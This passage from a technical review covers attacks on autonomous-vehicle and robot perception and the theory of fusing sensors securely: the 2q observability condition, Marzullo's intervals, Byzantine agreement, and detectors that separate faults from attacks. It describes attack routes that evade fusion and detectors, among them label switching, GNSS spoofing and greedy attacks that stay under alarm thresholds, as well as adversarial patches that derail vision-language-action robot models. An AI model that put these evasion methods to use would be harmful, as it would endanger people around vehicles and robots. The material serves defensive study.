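Sensor fusion does not guarantee protection either. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that changes only the LiDAR data, in a region chosen so that the LiDAR dominates the fused result. Similarly, in the random-fault experiments in Apollo, the camera could not make up for a misaligned LiDAR. How much protection fusion gives depends on what the software does when its sensors disagree.

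Many attacks on LiDAR perception use false points optimized in simulation, and it is unclear how precisely an attacker could reproduce them with a real signal. Some attacks also assume information that an outsider is unlikely to have. For example, one requires the victim's own LiDAR scan to compute the false GNSS signal that would distort that scan.

Many attacks also have to work for several frames in a row. Detectors sometimes miss an object briefly even without an attack, so tracking software keeps the object for a short time after a miss. Suppose the tracker drops a car only after five missed frames in a row, and an attack hides the car in 80% of frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of hiding it in any particular five would be 0.8⁵, or about one in three. An attack with a reported success rate of 80% can therefore be much less effective on the road. In practice successive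 frames are similar, so successes and failures tend to come in runs.

Distance also limits attackers. A false object must be close to force an immediate reaction, but close objects are the hardest to fake or hide because they fill more of the image and return more LiDAR points.

Research prototypes also leave out parts of real driving software. In one hardware test, researchers placed objects around a parked car so that small LiDAR errors made a prediction module expect the car to move, which could cause needless hard braking. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo would not have predicted a path for a parked car. Apollo also smooths each object's path before predicting its next move. Earlier attacks fooled a neural network that Apollo uses only when the object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. These features make driving smoother and happen to block some attacks.

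Finally, some errors are harmful only in particular situations. A missed stop sign matters at a junction with crossing traffic, and a delay in detection matters only if another vehicle is approaching fast enough. An attacker has to create such a situation or wait for one, and waiting takes little effort. A fleet that passes the same junction all day is much more likely to encounter a rare situation than a single car on a single trip.

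The remaining two findings favour the attacker. Tracking and prediction can amplify an error, as they do with the distant ghost car. An error in the vehicle's own position also affects more than navigation, because the software uses that position to place every object it detects.

### Twelve overlooked routes

The graphs also contain routes to harm that no published attack had used. Zhang and colleagues list twelve:

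| Error the attacker causes | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Camera or LiDAR keeps changing an object's type | Tracker discards the object's history |
| Camera or LiDAR data arrives late | Fusion combines two different moments |
| GNSS or inertial readings shift the car's own position | Wrong predictions for other vehicles |
| False LiDAR points disturb tracking | Wrong or lost tracks |
| False LiDAR points change an object's type | Wrong driving decision |
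| One physical object misleads both camera and LiDAR about its type | Wrong decision despite fusion |
| Detection errors tailored to tracking and prediction | Braking or collision |
| Sound or electromagnetic interference blurs the camera | Tracker loses or confuses objects |
| Coordinated errors in camera and LiDAR | Fusion accepts a false scene |
| Coordinated errors in GNSS and inertial sensors | Fusion accepts a false position |
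| False objects where the planner is overcautious | Car stops without need |
| A planned sequence of different attacks | Car stays blocked at a junction |

The team tried the first three on recorded drives, using separate published programs for detection, tracking and prediction. In the first trial, they switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and deleted the car's track. The new track was too short for the prediction module to use, so the car had no predicted path, even though the attack had not hidden it from the detector.

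In one case, a LiDAR delay of one second made the fusion software miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. In another, an error of less than a metre in the car's estimated position made the prediction module forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car.

All three results come from replaying recorded data, so the car could not brake or swerve in response to the errors. The team chose those errors directly instead of producing them with a physical attack. Zhang and colleagues say that judging feasibility would require further real-world tests. The other nine routes are supported only by reasoning about the graphs.

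### How much of this researchers have tested on the road

A second survey, *The Next Frontier in AV Security* by Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), covers 48 studies of attacks on perception published from 2019 to 2025. Only 15 included real-world testing, and fewer tested different kinds of weather. Seven dealt with sensor fusion, and some of those corrupted just one sensor. None of the 48 examined an attack that degrades a sensor gradually over a long period.

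Sixteen of the 48 papers proposed fusion as a defence. Khan and colleagues object that none of the 16 gave evidence that fusion would stop the attack it demonstrated, and they blame a common belief that redundancy by itself makes a system secure.

The gap also has practical causes. Testing fusion requires errors in several sensors at once, and commercial fusion software is mostly closed to academics. Simulators built for developing cars do not model how a laser affects a camera in fog. Closed tracks and safety drivers are expensive, and few groups know enough about signal processing, machine learning and car engineering to do all the work themselves.

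The survey's own experiment has the same limits. Khan and colleagues created a phantom pedestrian in both the camera and LiDAR data by pasting pictures of real pedestrians into recorded images and adding matching clusters of points to the LiDAR scans. They conclude that fusion can turn consistent false data into a confident detection. This is unsurprising, because the software received what amounts to a good recording of a pedestrian. Producing the two signals on a road would be much harder. The researchers estimate that the signals would have to coincide to within 10 to 50 milliseconds, and a car moving at 30 m/s travels 1.5 metres in 50 milliseconds. Sunlight, dust and the camera's infrared filters would also interfere. Khan and colleagues acknowledge these limits and do not claim that the complete attack would work.

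Neither survey establishes how attacks affect newer systems that replace the chain of modules with one large network. Zhang and colleagues exclude them. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) tested some in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. These models take camera images and a written instruction, and output a robot's movements. A small coloured patch in the camera's view reduced the robots' success at simulated tasks by up to 100%. Such a model may have no separate tracker to filter out a brief error and no second sensor to check the camera against, so a successful attack directly changes the robot's movements.

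## How many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate

Engineers cannot calculate how often an attacker will corrupt two sensors at once, because attacks have no stable rate. Theorists therefore use a worst-case count instead of a failure rate. They assume that an attacker, who may know the whole design, can corrupt at most q of a system's n sensors and make them report anything. The software is not told which sensors are corrupted.

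### Fusing intervals

The simplest case is a group of sensors that all measure the same quantity. In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990), each sensor reports an interval instead of a single number. An uncorrupted sensor's interval always contains the true value. If at most f of the n sensors are corrupted, the true value lies in at least n − f intervals, so software can rule out every point that lies in fewer. The fused result is the smallest interval that contains all the remaining points.

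Suppose five sensors measure a distance of 10.0 metres and f = 2, so a point must lie in at least three intervals. The honest sensors report [9.8, 10.2], [9.9, 10.3] and [9.7, 10.1]. The result depends on what the two corrupted sensors report:

| Corrupted sensors | Their intervals (m) | Fused interval (m) | Width (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild faults | [2.0, 2.4] and [13.0, 13.4] | [9.9, 10.1] | 0.2 |
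| Chosen lies | [10.05, 10.45] and [10.1, 10.5] | [9.9, 10.3] | 0.4 |
| Very wide lies | [9.0, 11.0] from both | [9.7, 10.3] | 0.6 |

The wildly wrong readings have no effect, because their intervals overlap with no others. The attacker's false readings overlap with the top of one correct interval, so every point up to 10.3 still lies in three intervals. The fused interval doubles in width and its midpoint moves by 10 centimetres, but it still contains the true value.

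Marzullo proves two limits on the width of the fused interval. If f is less than n/2, the fused interval is no wider than some sensor's interval, but that sensor may be corrupted. With the chosen lies, the fused interval reaches this limit of 0.4 metres, the width of all five sensors' intervals. With the very wide lies, which look like readings from imprecise sensors, the fused interval is wider than every honest interval. If f is less than n/3, the fused interval is no wider than some honest sensor's interval. This stronger guarantee takes seven sensors for f = 2, but software can make the two extra sensors unnecessary by rejecting any interval wider than the sensor's specification allows.

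Neither guarantee holds if more than f sensors are corrupted. For example, if three of the five sensors report [20.0, 20.4], the fused interval is also [20.0, 20.4], which is as narrow as an uncorrupted sensor's interval but 10 metres from the true value.

*Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) used a computer-checked proof to confirm that the fused interval contains the true value when at most f sensors are faulty. But Rushby also notes that a tiny change in one reading can make the result jump. If both corrupted sensors report [10.31, 10.71] m, the fused interval is [9.9, 10.1] m. If they lower their readings by one centimetre, their intervals touch an honest sensor's interval and the upper end of the fused interval jumps to 10.3 m. An attacker could switch back and forth between these readings, and each jump could jolt the motors or brakes.

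Rushby prefers a rule by Schmid and Schossmaier, which takes the (f + 1)th largest lower end and the (f + 1)th smallest upper end. It gives [9.9, 10.3] both before and after the one-centimetre change. It is somewhat less accurate against wild faults, where it gives [9.8, 10.2] instead of [9.9, 10.1].

### The 2q condition

A robot's sensors often measure different parts of the state, so software has to combine their readings over time. Control theorists call a state *observable* if the readings over time determine it uniquely. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) showed in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* that software can recover the state of a noise-free linear system despite any q corrupted sensors if and only if the state stays observable after any 2q sensors are removed.

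To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that removing some 2q sensors makes the state unobservable. Two different states, x₁ and x₂, then produce the same readings at all the remaining sensors. Divide the removed sensors into two groups of q, called G₁ and G₂, and compare two situations:

- The true state is x₁, and an attacker makes G₂ report what it would report in state x₂.
- The true state is x₂, and an attacker makes G₁ report what it would report in state x₁.

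In both situations, the readings from G₁ fit x₁, those from G₂ fit x₂, and the remaining readings fit both. The data are identical, so no algorithm can determine which state is true.

The condition is also sufficient. Suppose two states could each explain the readings with at most q corrupted sensors. At most 2q sensors are corrupted in one explanation or the other, so at least n − 2q are uncorrupted in both. By assumption, those sensors determine the state uniquely, so the two states must be the same.

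If q is at least half of n, removing 2q sensors leaves none. Software can therefore guarantee recovery only if fewer than half of the sensors are corrupted. A method that tolerates more needs something beyond the readings and a publicly known model, such as prior reasons to trust particular sensors or a signal the attacker does not control.

A system cannot always correct an attack, even when fewer than half of its sensors are corrupted. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014) models a ground robot that gets its position from GPS and its speed from two wheel encoders. Removing GPS and one encoder leaves only a speed reading, which cannot determine the position. The robot therefore cannot correct every attack on a single sensor, although one is less than half of three. If an attacker shifts the GPS position by 5 metres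 from the start, all the readings are exactly what an unattacked robot 5 metres away would produce.

Detecting an attack takes less redundancy than correcting it. Mishra and colleagues compare the problem to error-correcting codes, which need more spare data to repair errors than to detect them. To detect an attack on any q sensors, the system's state only has to be observable from the sensors that remain when any q are removed.

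An attacker may also corrupt commands. Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues (2019), in *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks*, prove a matching condition for q corrupted sensors and r corrupted commands. Whichever 2q sensors are removed, the rest must determine the state even if any 2r commands are unknown. The limit of half the sensors has no general equivalent for commands. In some systems, software can recover the state even if every command is corrupted, though it might then be unable to steer the robot.

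### Finding the corrupted sensors

The proof shows that only one state can explain the readings, but not how to find it. The direct method tries every set of n − q sensors until it finds one whose readings all fit a single state. There are 120 sets to try with three corrupted sensors out of ten, but about 4 × 10¹⁵ with 20 out of 60. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case.

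Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi proposed replacing the search with a convex optimization problem, which computers can solve quickly. But Shoukry and colleagues found cases where this method returned the wrong state.

Their own method still searches, but uses each failure to narrow the search. A logic solver proposes a set of uncorrupted sensors, and a second program looks for a state that fits all their readings. If no state fits, the second program looks for a small group of sensors in the set that contradict one another. At least one sensor in that group must be corrupted, so the solver rules out every set that contains the whole group. A contradiction among three sensors can eliminate a huge number of sets at once.

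In simulations, learning from small contradictions reduced the number of guesses about 50-fold on average, compared with ruling out one guess at a time. In some of the other speed tests, half of the sensors were attacked. The paper's theorem rules out any guarantee of the right answer in that case, so those tests are evidence about speed but not security.

### What noise changes

Noise makes even uncorrupted sensors disagree slightly, so software can no longer require a perfect fit. Mishra and colleagues first work out the best result that anyone could guarantee. An attacker can make the corrupted sensors always report zero, so that they carry no information. Even software that could identify the corrupted sensors would then have only the others to work with, and the attacker can choose which sensors to corrupt so that the least accurate set remains.

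The noise variances used earlier for the LandShark robot were 0.01 for each of its two encoders and 0.04 for GPS. Combining all three speed sources, without the filter's prediction, gives an estimate with a variance of 1/225, or 0.0044. If an attacker corrupts one encoder, the other encoder and GPS give a variance of 1/125, or 0.008. No method can guarantee a smaller error against an attacker who may corrupt any one source.

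Mishra and colleagues' search for a consistent set of sensors, described earlier, can come as close to this limit as desired with high probability, but only if the software collects readings for long enough. A vehicle may have only about a second to do so, as in the earlier drift example.

Shoukry and colleagues instead assume a fixed bound on the noise. An attack small enough to look like noise can then do only limited harm. Their bound on the squared error is proportional to the squared noise bound and to the factor

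1 + 2/(1 − Δ)

where Δ describes how much of the information in a set of n − q or more sensors could come from q corrupted ones. For identical sensors that measure a single number, Δ = q/(n − q). The factor is 3.4 for one corrupted sensor out of seven, 7 for two out of five, and 103 for 50 out of 101. A system close to the half limit therefore has a guarantee on paper that may be too loose to use.

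For systems with noise, Nakahira and Mo (2018), in *Attack-Resilient H2, H∞, and ℓ1 State Estimator*, require only that the error stay bounded. The software doesn't have to identify the corrupted sensors. They prove that a bounded error requires the state to be *detectable* after removing any 2q sensors, meaning that any part of the state the remaining sensors miss settles down on its own, like the temperature in the drift example. A vehicle's position doesn't settle down on its own, so this weaker condition doesn't reduce the number of position sensors the vehicle needs.

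Their estimator runs a separate filter for every set of n − q sensors and discards a filter once its residuals are larger than noise could cause. It then combines the remaining estimates, for instance by taking the midpoint of the highest and lowest. The number of filters grows as fast as the number of sets in the direct search.

### Why agreement costs more than estimation

The discussion so far assumes that one computer reads all the sensors, so a corrupted sensor can give it only one reading at a time. Some systems run several computers in parallel in case one fails, and a corrupted component can then send each computer a different value. Marzullo notes that a control program running on several computers needs a separate agreement protocol to share the sensor values.

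Lamport and colleagues proved that if messages are unsigned, a system needs at least 3f + 1 components to reach agreement despite f Byzantine faults. Three components are therefore too few to tolerate one fault. Suppose computer A sends its speed reading to B and C, which then send each other the value they received. If B received 10 but C reports receiving 20, B cannot tell whether A sent two different values or C misreported the value.

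B has to accept 10, because A may be working correctly. C received 20 from A and a report from B that A sent 10, so by the same reasoning C has to accept 20. If A did send 10 to B and 20 to C, then B and C accept different values even though both are working correctly.

A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. If C sends a false value, B has 10 from both A and D, and 20 only from C. If A sends conflicting values, B, C and D relay them accurately, so all three hold the same set of values and can apply the same rule to reach the same result.

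A single estimator needs only 2f + 1 sensors that measure the same quantity, because its answer does not have to match another computer's. Marzullo's n/3 limit has a different cause, which is how wide one computer's fused interval can become. Signatures remove the need for 3f + 1 components, because B can show C the message that A signed. But a signature doesn't make A's reading true, so a vote among sensors still needs most of the sensors to be correct.

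Computers that need only similar answers don't have to reach exact agreement. *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms* (Ao, Wang and colleagues, 2015) compares Byzantine agreement with Marzullo's method by the largest disagreement that faulty inputs can cause. But closer agreement can mean larger errors. *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) simulated two computers fusing data from ten sensors, of which one to seven were faulty. Of three linear fusion rules, the one that gave consensus the most weight kept the computers' answers closest together but had the largest errors. Marzullo's method performed well when no more than a third of the sensors were faulty.

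### Counting efforts instead of sensors

All these guarantees assume that at most q sensors are corrupted. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) relies on the fact that, under this assumption, every group of n − q of the n sensors includes an honest one if n − 2q is at least 1. The paper suggests adding redundant sensors to security-critical systems to meet this condition.

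Adding sensors can make a system easier to deceive. Suppose a car takes the median of position estimates from one GNSS receiver, one camera and one LiDAR. It can tolerate one corrupted source, so a transmitter that deceives the GNSS receiver can't control the median. With two more GNSS receivers, the car has five sources and can tolerate two corrupted ones. But the same transmitter can deceive all three receivers, and because they are now the majority, they determine the median.

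Identical sensors from one manufacturer have a similar problem, because one software flaw can expose them all. The relevant measure is therefore the number of separate efforts an attack takes, not the number of sensors it corrupts.

The proof of the 2q condition still works with this change. Engineers list every group of sensors that one effort could corrupt. Software can correct the errors from any single effort if the state stays observable after removing any two of those groups. In the car, the three GNSS receivers form one group, and the camera and the LiDAR are each a separate group. Removing any two groups leaves a source of position, so software can correct the attack if it gives the three receivers a single vote.

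The result depends on finding every group of sensors that can be corrupted together. If the camera and the LiDAR both work out their position from the same stored map, an attacker who alters the map corrupts both. Removing that group and the GNSS group leaves no sensors. The readings cannot show whether every group has been found, because a majority of corrupted sensors that agree with each other looks the same as a healthy majority.

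The count also depends on the period it covers. Most of the theorems assume that the attacker corrupts the same sensors the whole time. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues consider this realistic if reaching a new sensor takes much longer than the system takes to respond. But an attacker who already has access to four sensors could corrupt a different one every second. Marzullo allows for sensors that fail and recover, but counts every sensor that gives a wrong reading within a certain time window towards f, so all four may count even though only one is wrong at any moment.

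### Diverse and protected sensors

A single attack is less likely to corrupt several sensors if they are of different kinds, but their readings are harder to compare than those of identical sensors. Marzullo's intervals make the comparison easier because each one reflects the uncertainty of its own sensor. Software can also derive an interval from an indirect measurement, such as a temperature interval from a pressure reading.

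One of Marzullo's examples is a train whose position comes from track circuits, which detect whether a train is on a stretch of track. The position can also be estimated from the commands sent to the train since it started. Corrupting the track circuits does not directly affect this second estimate, but it is only as accurate as the model of how the train responds.

Even when a system uses different types of sensors, one attack can defeat more than one of them. In the research described earlier, a single object went undetected by both a camera and a LiDAR.

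Protecting some sensors can change how many corrupted ones a system tolerates, because the 2q sensors in the condition then come only from those the attacker can reach. If GPS is safe, the ground robot of Shoukry and colleagues can lose both encoders and still work out its position and speed. They in effect assumed GPS was safe in their experiments, because they attacked only the encoders, one at a time. The software identified the corrupted encoder and kept a good estimate of the robot's state. On a real robot, however, GPS is the sensor an attacker can spoof by radio from a distance. Protecting both encoders instead would not help, because speed alone does not determine position.

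Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi show that a secure local control loop can increase the number of attacks that software can correct. The loop links sensors and actuators without using the channels under attack. It changes how the parts of the state affect one another, so each sensor's readings can reveal more of the state over time.

### Hiding the model

In the proof of the 2q condition, the attacker makes q sensors report exactly what they would report in another state, which requires a model of the system. *A Moving Target Approach for Identifying Malicious Sensors in Control Systems* (Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2016) proposes changing the system in ways the attacker cannot predict. The matrices A and C switch between several versions in a secret order, which a cryptographic random-number generator produces. The machine and the defender share the generator's starting value, which the attacker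 does not know.

Suppose a quantity shrinks at each step to either 90% or 80% of its previous value, and the secret sequence determines which. An attacker who wants a sensor to report a believable value 2 units too high must add an error that starts at 2 and shrinks by the same factor as the quantity at each step. Over 20 steps, the chance of guessing the whole sequence is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. A wrong guess produces readings that could not have come from any starting value, so the defender can tell the sensor is corrupted without comparing it with any other.

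If software can identify every corrupted sensor this way, it can discard them all and use the rest. The state then only has to stay observable when any q sensors are removed, instead of any 2q. With three sensors that each determine the whole state, the system could tolerate two corrupted ones, which is more than half.

This result depends on the attacker being unable to read the commands or the true sensor values. In the shrinking example, an attacker who could read a sensor could multiply its true values by 1.1, and the record would look like a healthy one with a starting value 10% higher, whatever the secret sequence was. Weerakkody and Sinopoli acknowledge this and argue that someone who biases a sensor physically may not be able to read it. They also acknowledge that a real machine's inertia probably prevents changes at every step, so the attacker has fewer guesses to make. In a noisy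 system, their guarantee of identification covers only attacks that make the estimation error grow without limit.

The method seems poorly suited to a vehicle's position. A designer can't change the laws of motion that relate position to speed, so the secret changes would have to be in the sensors. For example, a sensor could multiply its readings by a secret, changing factor before sending them. This would expose someone who adds false numbers to the data on the way to the computer, but not a false GNSS signal, because the receiver would apply the secret factor to the false position too.

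## Telling an attack from a fault

Software that has identified a corrupted sensor still has to decide what to do with it. If a car's GPS receiver loses its signal in a tunnel, the car should ignore the receiver for a minute and then use it again. But if someone is spoofing the receiver, the car should stop using it, even if its readings start to look normal.

Industrial plants face the same choice. Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020), in *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, interviewed 19 researchers, security experts and plant engineers who work with industrial control systems. Eighteen had not adopted any method for telling attacks from faults, or did not know of a reliable one. Yet plants usually keep the process running while a maintenance team deals with a fault, whereas they may shut down for hours after an attack. Mistaking a fault for an attack can therefore stop production unnecessarily,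 and an attack mistaken for a fault can continue after the repair.

### Does a safe response depend on the cause?

An opposing view from safety engineering is that a system can respond safely without identifying the cause. A controller gives a dangerous command when its picture of the machine is wrong, whether because of a broken wire or a false signal. Investigators may never find out who caused an error or why. Designers can't control attackers, so they should start from the losses they must prevent, such as a collision, and design the system so that no wrong reading can cause them. For example, a car that slows down whenever its position sources disagree is safer both in a tunnel and under attack.

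This argument is convincing for the next few seconds but not for the next hour. Once the sources agree again, whether the car should rely on GPS depends on why they disagreed. The cause also affects which other sensors to suspect. An attack on one sensor is a reason to check the rest, while a worn encoder doesn't cast doubt on the GPS receiver. If a car always stops when two sources disagree, anyone who can corrupt one source can stop the car.

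### Short faults and lasting ones

Park and colleagues published a method in 2015 that separates errors by how long they last. It relies on a *transient-fault model*, which describes how often a sensor goes wrong in normal use. The model has three numbers:

- the error bound ε, beyond which a reading counts as faulty
- the window w, a number of consecutive readings
- the permitted faults e, the largest number of faulty readings that a healthy sensor produces in any window.

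One version of the model for the LandShark's GPS speed has ε = 0.19 m/s, w = 50 and e = 9. It allows up to nine readings in any 50 to be wrong by more than 0.19 m/s, which at ten readings a second is a total of 0.9 seconds in any five. If a sensor stays within its limits, its faults are transient and the robot should keep using it. If it ever exceeds them, Park and colleagues call it *attacked*, although the cause may be a permanent fault.

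The software cannot count faulty readings directly, because it does not know the true speed. Instead it compares the sensors in pairs. Two sensors are *weakly inconsistent* at a given moment if at least one of them is faulty. This must be the case if their readings differ by more than their error bounds allow:

|y₁ − y₂| > ε₁ + ε₂

Two sensors are *strongly inconsistent* if at least one of them has exceeded its permitted number of faults. This must be true if they conflict more than e₁ + e₂ times within one window, because sensors within their limits of e₁ and e₂ faults could not conflict that often.

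Park and colleagues prove two theorems about these pairs. The detection theorem is that if any pair is strongly inconsistent, at least one sensor is attacked. The identification theorem is that if at most *a* sensors are attacked, any sensor strongly inconsistent with more than *a* others is attacked. If it were not, all of those others would be, which would exceed the limit of *a*. Neither theorem can produce a false alarm if the fault models are correct.

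Suppose the LandShark's left encoder jumps to 1.80 m/s while the right encoder reads 1.04 and GPS reads 0.90, as in the earlier wheel slip. In a 50-reading window, each encoder is permitted 11 faults and GPS is permitted 9, so the limit on conflicts is 20 between an encoder and GPS and 22 between the two encoders. After 21 readings, the left encoder has passed its limit with GPS, so one of the two is attacked. After 23 readings, it has also passed its limit with the right encoder. It is now strongly inconsistent with two sensors, so if at most one sensor is attacked, it must be the left encoder. If the wheel regains its grip after one second, the count stops at 10 and no alarm goes off.

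The identification theorem requires a to be less than n − 1, because if n − 1 sensors could be attacked, a sensor that conflicted with all the others might be the only correct one. The theorem therefore allows 13 attacked sensors out of 15, while the limit in the theory of secure estimation is half the sensors. However, the theorem guarantees only that the software will not identify a correct sensor as attacked. To be sure of identifying a sensor that conflicts with every correct one, the correct sensors must outnumber the attacked ones. If three of five sensors are attacked and all report the same false speed, for example, each conflicts with only the two correct sensors, so the software cannot identify any of the three.

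Few manufacturers publish transient-fault models, so Park and colleagues built theirs from training drives at a known speed. For each window length, they plotted the worst share of faulty readings against the error bound. As the bound shrinks, this share rises slowly at first, then steeply once ordinary noise starts to exceed the bound. They chose the point just before the steep rise. Allowing some faults makes the bounds much tighter. The GPS bound falls from 0.48 m/s when no reading may exceed it to 0.19 m/s with a 50-reading window.

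A fault model may not suit conditions that differ from the training drives. In *Adaptive Transient Fault Model for Sensor Attack Detection*, Jo, Park and colleagues found that the left encoder of another robot, the Jackal, needed an error bound of 0.04 m/s when the robot drove at 0.4 m/s, but 0.16 m/s at 1.6 m/s. A model built for high speed is therefore too tolerant at low speed. When they chose the model according to the robot's speed, detection of a constant 0.22 m/s error rose from 14% to 100%, and detection of a constant 0.11 m/s error rose from 5.5% to 58%.

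### The LandShark experiment

To test the method, Park and colleagues recorded 17 LandShark runs of about 50 seconds each, then added errors to the recorded readings of one of the three speed sensors. They tried three attacks. One added a constant 0.8 m/s, and another added a random amount between 0 and 0.8 m/s to each reading. The third, a *greedy attack*, used the other sensors' readings to choose the false value that would widen the fused interval the most without standing out.

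For comparison, they also tested a detector based on interval fusion, which raises an alarm when a sensor's interval does not overlap the fused one. These are the percentages of tests that raised an alarm:

| Detector | No attack | Constant error | Random error | Greedy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval fusion | 0.06 | 62.7 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Pairs, 10-reading window | 0.64 | 99.7 | 36.1 | 0.48 |
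| Pairs, 50-reading window | 0 | 100 | 93.3 | 0 |
| Pairs, 200-reading window | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

With the longest window, the method detected both simple attacks in every test and raised no false alarms, but it never detected the greedy attack. With the 10-reading window, it raised an alarm in 0.48% of tests with the greedy attack, which is not a success because it also did so in 0.64% of tests without any attack. The method identified the attacked sensor at almost the same rates as it detected attacks.

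The 17 runs produced no false alarms, but they provided only about eight and a half minutes of testing because a 200-reading window takes 20 seconds to fill. The true rate could plausibly be as high as one false alarm every three minutes.

Longer windows also delay detection. With the 200-reading window, a sensor pair must conflict at least 47 times to trigger an alarm, which takes at least 4.7 seconds if the sensors agreed beforehand. Park and colleagues call the extra delay marginal, which is reasonable for a robot moving at 1 m/s. A car at 30 m/s would travel 141 metres in 4.7 seconds.

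No window reliably detects the greedy attack, but longer windows reduce the error an attacker can introduce undetected. Suppose both encoders give 1.00 m/s and the attacker controls GPS. The false GPS speed can be 0.80 m/s too high without setting off the interval-fusion alarm. The pairwise method allows 0.52 m/s with a 10-reading window and 0.31 m/s with a 200-reading window, because the error bounds are tighter. A detection rate of zero does not show this improvement, and Urbina and colleagues criticize detection rates for this reason.

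In their 2017 paper, Park and colleagues also simulated 200 systems with 15 sensors each, seven of them attacked. The pairwise method again did much better than interval fusion, and with some windows it could now detect the greedy attack. They suggest that the attack is harder because the attacker has more pairs to keep consistent. Each false reading has to agree with eight correct sensors instead of two. But the correct readings in these tests came from the same fault models that the detector used, so the simulations do not show what happens when the models are wrong.

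### Attacks that look like transient faults

Ahmed and colleagues object that the 2015 method cannot detect permanent faults, such as a cut sensor wire, that it does not account for attackers who imitate a transient fault, and that it needs several sensors for the same quantity.

The objection about permanent faults is partly wrong. A sensor with a lasting error has more faults than the method permits, so the method can detect it, but labels it as attacked. The badly calibrated sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 would have received the same label. The method therefore distinguishes short errors from lasting ones, but doesn't show whether a lasting error comes from a fault or an attack. This is enough to decide whether to keep using a sensor, but not whether to call a mechanic or a security team.

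The objection that attacks can imitate transient faults is a fair criticism of the 2015 paper, which leaves such attacks to future work. The 2017 paper analyses them and limits the harm they can do, but it does not try to detect them, because any alarm for them would also go off for genuine transient faults.

With the 200-reading window, the LandShark's three sensors are allowed at most 36, 37 and 10 faulty readings, or 83 in total. Interval fusion that tolerates one faulty sensor can exclude the true speed only when two are faulty in the same round. Each such round uses two of the 83 faulty readings, so there can be at most 41 in the window, even if an attacker picks them. The software takes the last 200 fused intervals and uses a motion model to project each one forward to the present. It then fuses them by Marzullo's rule, allowing for 41 wrong ones. The resulting *filtered fusion interval*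 is certain to contain the true speed, as long as every sensor stays within its limit on faulty readings and the motion model is right.

The protection makes the estimate less precise. Fused intervals that contained the true speed were 0.26 m/s wide on average. The filtered interval was 0.33 m/s wide if the robot's speed could change unpredictably by up to 0.001 m/s per reading, and 0.67 m/s wide if it could change by up to 0.005 m/s.

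The detector can miss some attacks that break this guarantee's assumption. The guarantee assumes that GPS gives at most 10 faulty readings in 200, but the detector ignores up to 46 conflicts between GPS and the left encoder, because the encoder might have caused 36 of them. If the encoders are working well, an attacker can therefore corrupt 30 GPS readings in every 200 without setting off the alarm.

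### Looking at where the error enters

Some methods use the direction of an error instead of its duration. Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, apply this idea to false commands. Their diagnostic filter estimates η, the part of the machine's motion that its commands and normal behaviour do not explain. A false command α can push the state only in directions that real commands can, so η = Bα. A fault f pushes it in directions that engineers know from studying how parts fail, so η = Ef. The filter then computes

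M = (distance from η to the nearest Bα) − (distance from η to the nearest Ef)

A negative M indicates an attack and a positive M a fault. In Roy and Dey's simulated machine, commands push the state along (3, 2) and the fault pushes it along (2, 5). If the filter finds η = (2, 5), its distance is zero to the fault directions and 3.05 to the attack directions, so M is 3.05, which correctly indicates a fault.

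The simulation covered one fault and one attack, and the filter classified both correctly. But the method assumes that every part of the state has a sensor, that no attacker corrupts those sensors, and that faults and attacks never happen together. It also fails when a fault and an attack can act on the machine in the same direction. For example, a weak motor acts in the same direction as a command to slow down, so an attacker can imitate the fault exactly, which Roy and Dey call a fault-mimicking attack.

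*Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* places one detector beside the controller and another beside the machine. The detector at the controller checks whether the readings fit the commands, and the one at the machine checks whether the commands fit the readings. Suppose a robot is moving at 1.2 m/s and should slow to 1.0, but someone on the network changes the reading to 0.8, so the controller commands the robot to speed up. The detector at the robot receives the original reading of 1.2, so it can detect that the command is wrong. If a faulty encoder produces the 0.8 instead, speeding up is the correct response to that reading, so only the controller's detector should raise an alarm.

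The method needs no secret signals or changes to the machine, but the paper tests it only in simulation. Like the two-filter method of Taheri and colleagues, it would classify a spoofed GPS receiver as a fault.

Faults and attacks can also occur together and hide each other. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) warns that separate tests for each may then give the wrong diagnosis, and notes that very little research has tried to detect both at once.

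Physical measurements alone may not be enough to tell an attack from a fault. Ahmed and colleagues show pressure data from a water-distribution testbed in which a statistical detector cannot distinguish a leak caused by an attack from a similar fault. They suggest also checking network traffic, where an attacker who alters data in transit may leave traces. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar idea for distributed energy systems, combining software logs with physical measurements. The five case studies used to evaluate the method include false data, ordinary faults and attacks on computer memory. Such logs are much less useful against spoofing, which does not tamper with the network.

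### Rare attacks and common faults

Even good evidence of an attack may leave a fault as the likelier explanation. Suppose benign anomalies occur on 1 trip in 100 and attacks on 1 in 100,000. A car then observes a pattern of errors that is 50 times as likely under an attack as in a benign anomaly. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack:

(50 × 1/100,000) / (50 × 1/100,000 + 1/100) ≈ 4.8%

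Ten million trips would include 100 attacks and 100,000 benign anomalies. If every attack produces the pattern but only one benign anomaly in 50 does, the pattern would appear in all 100 attacks and in 2,000 benign anomalies. The pattern would have to be 1,000 times as likely in an attack as in a benign anomaly for the two explanations to be equally probable.

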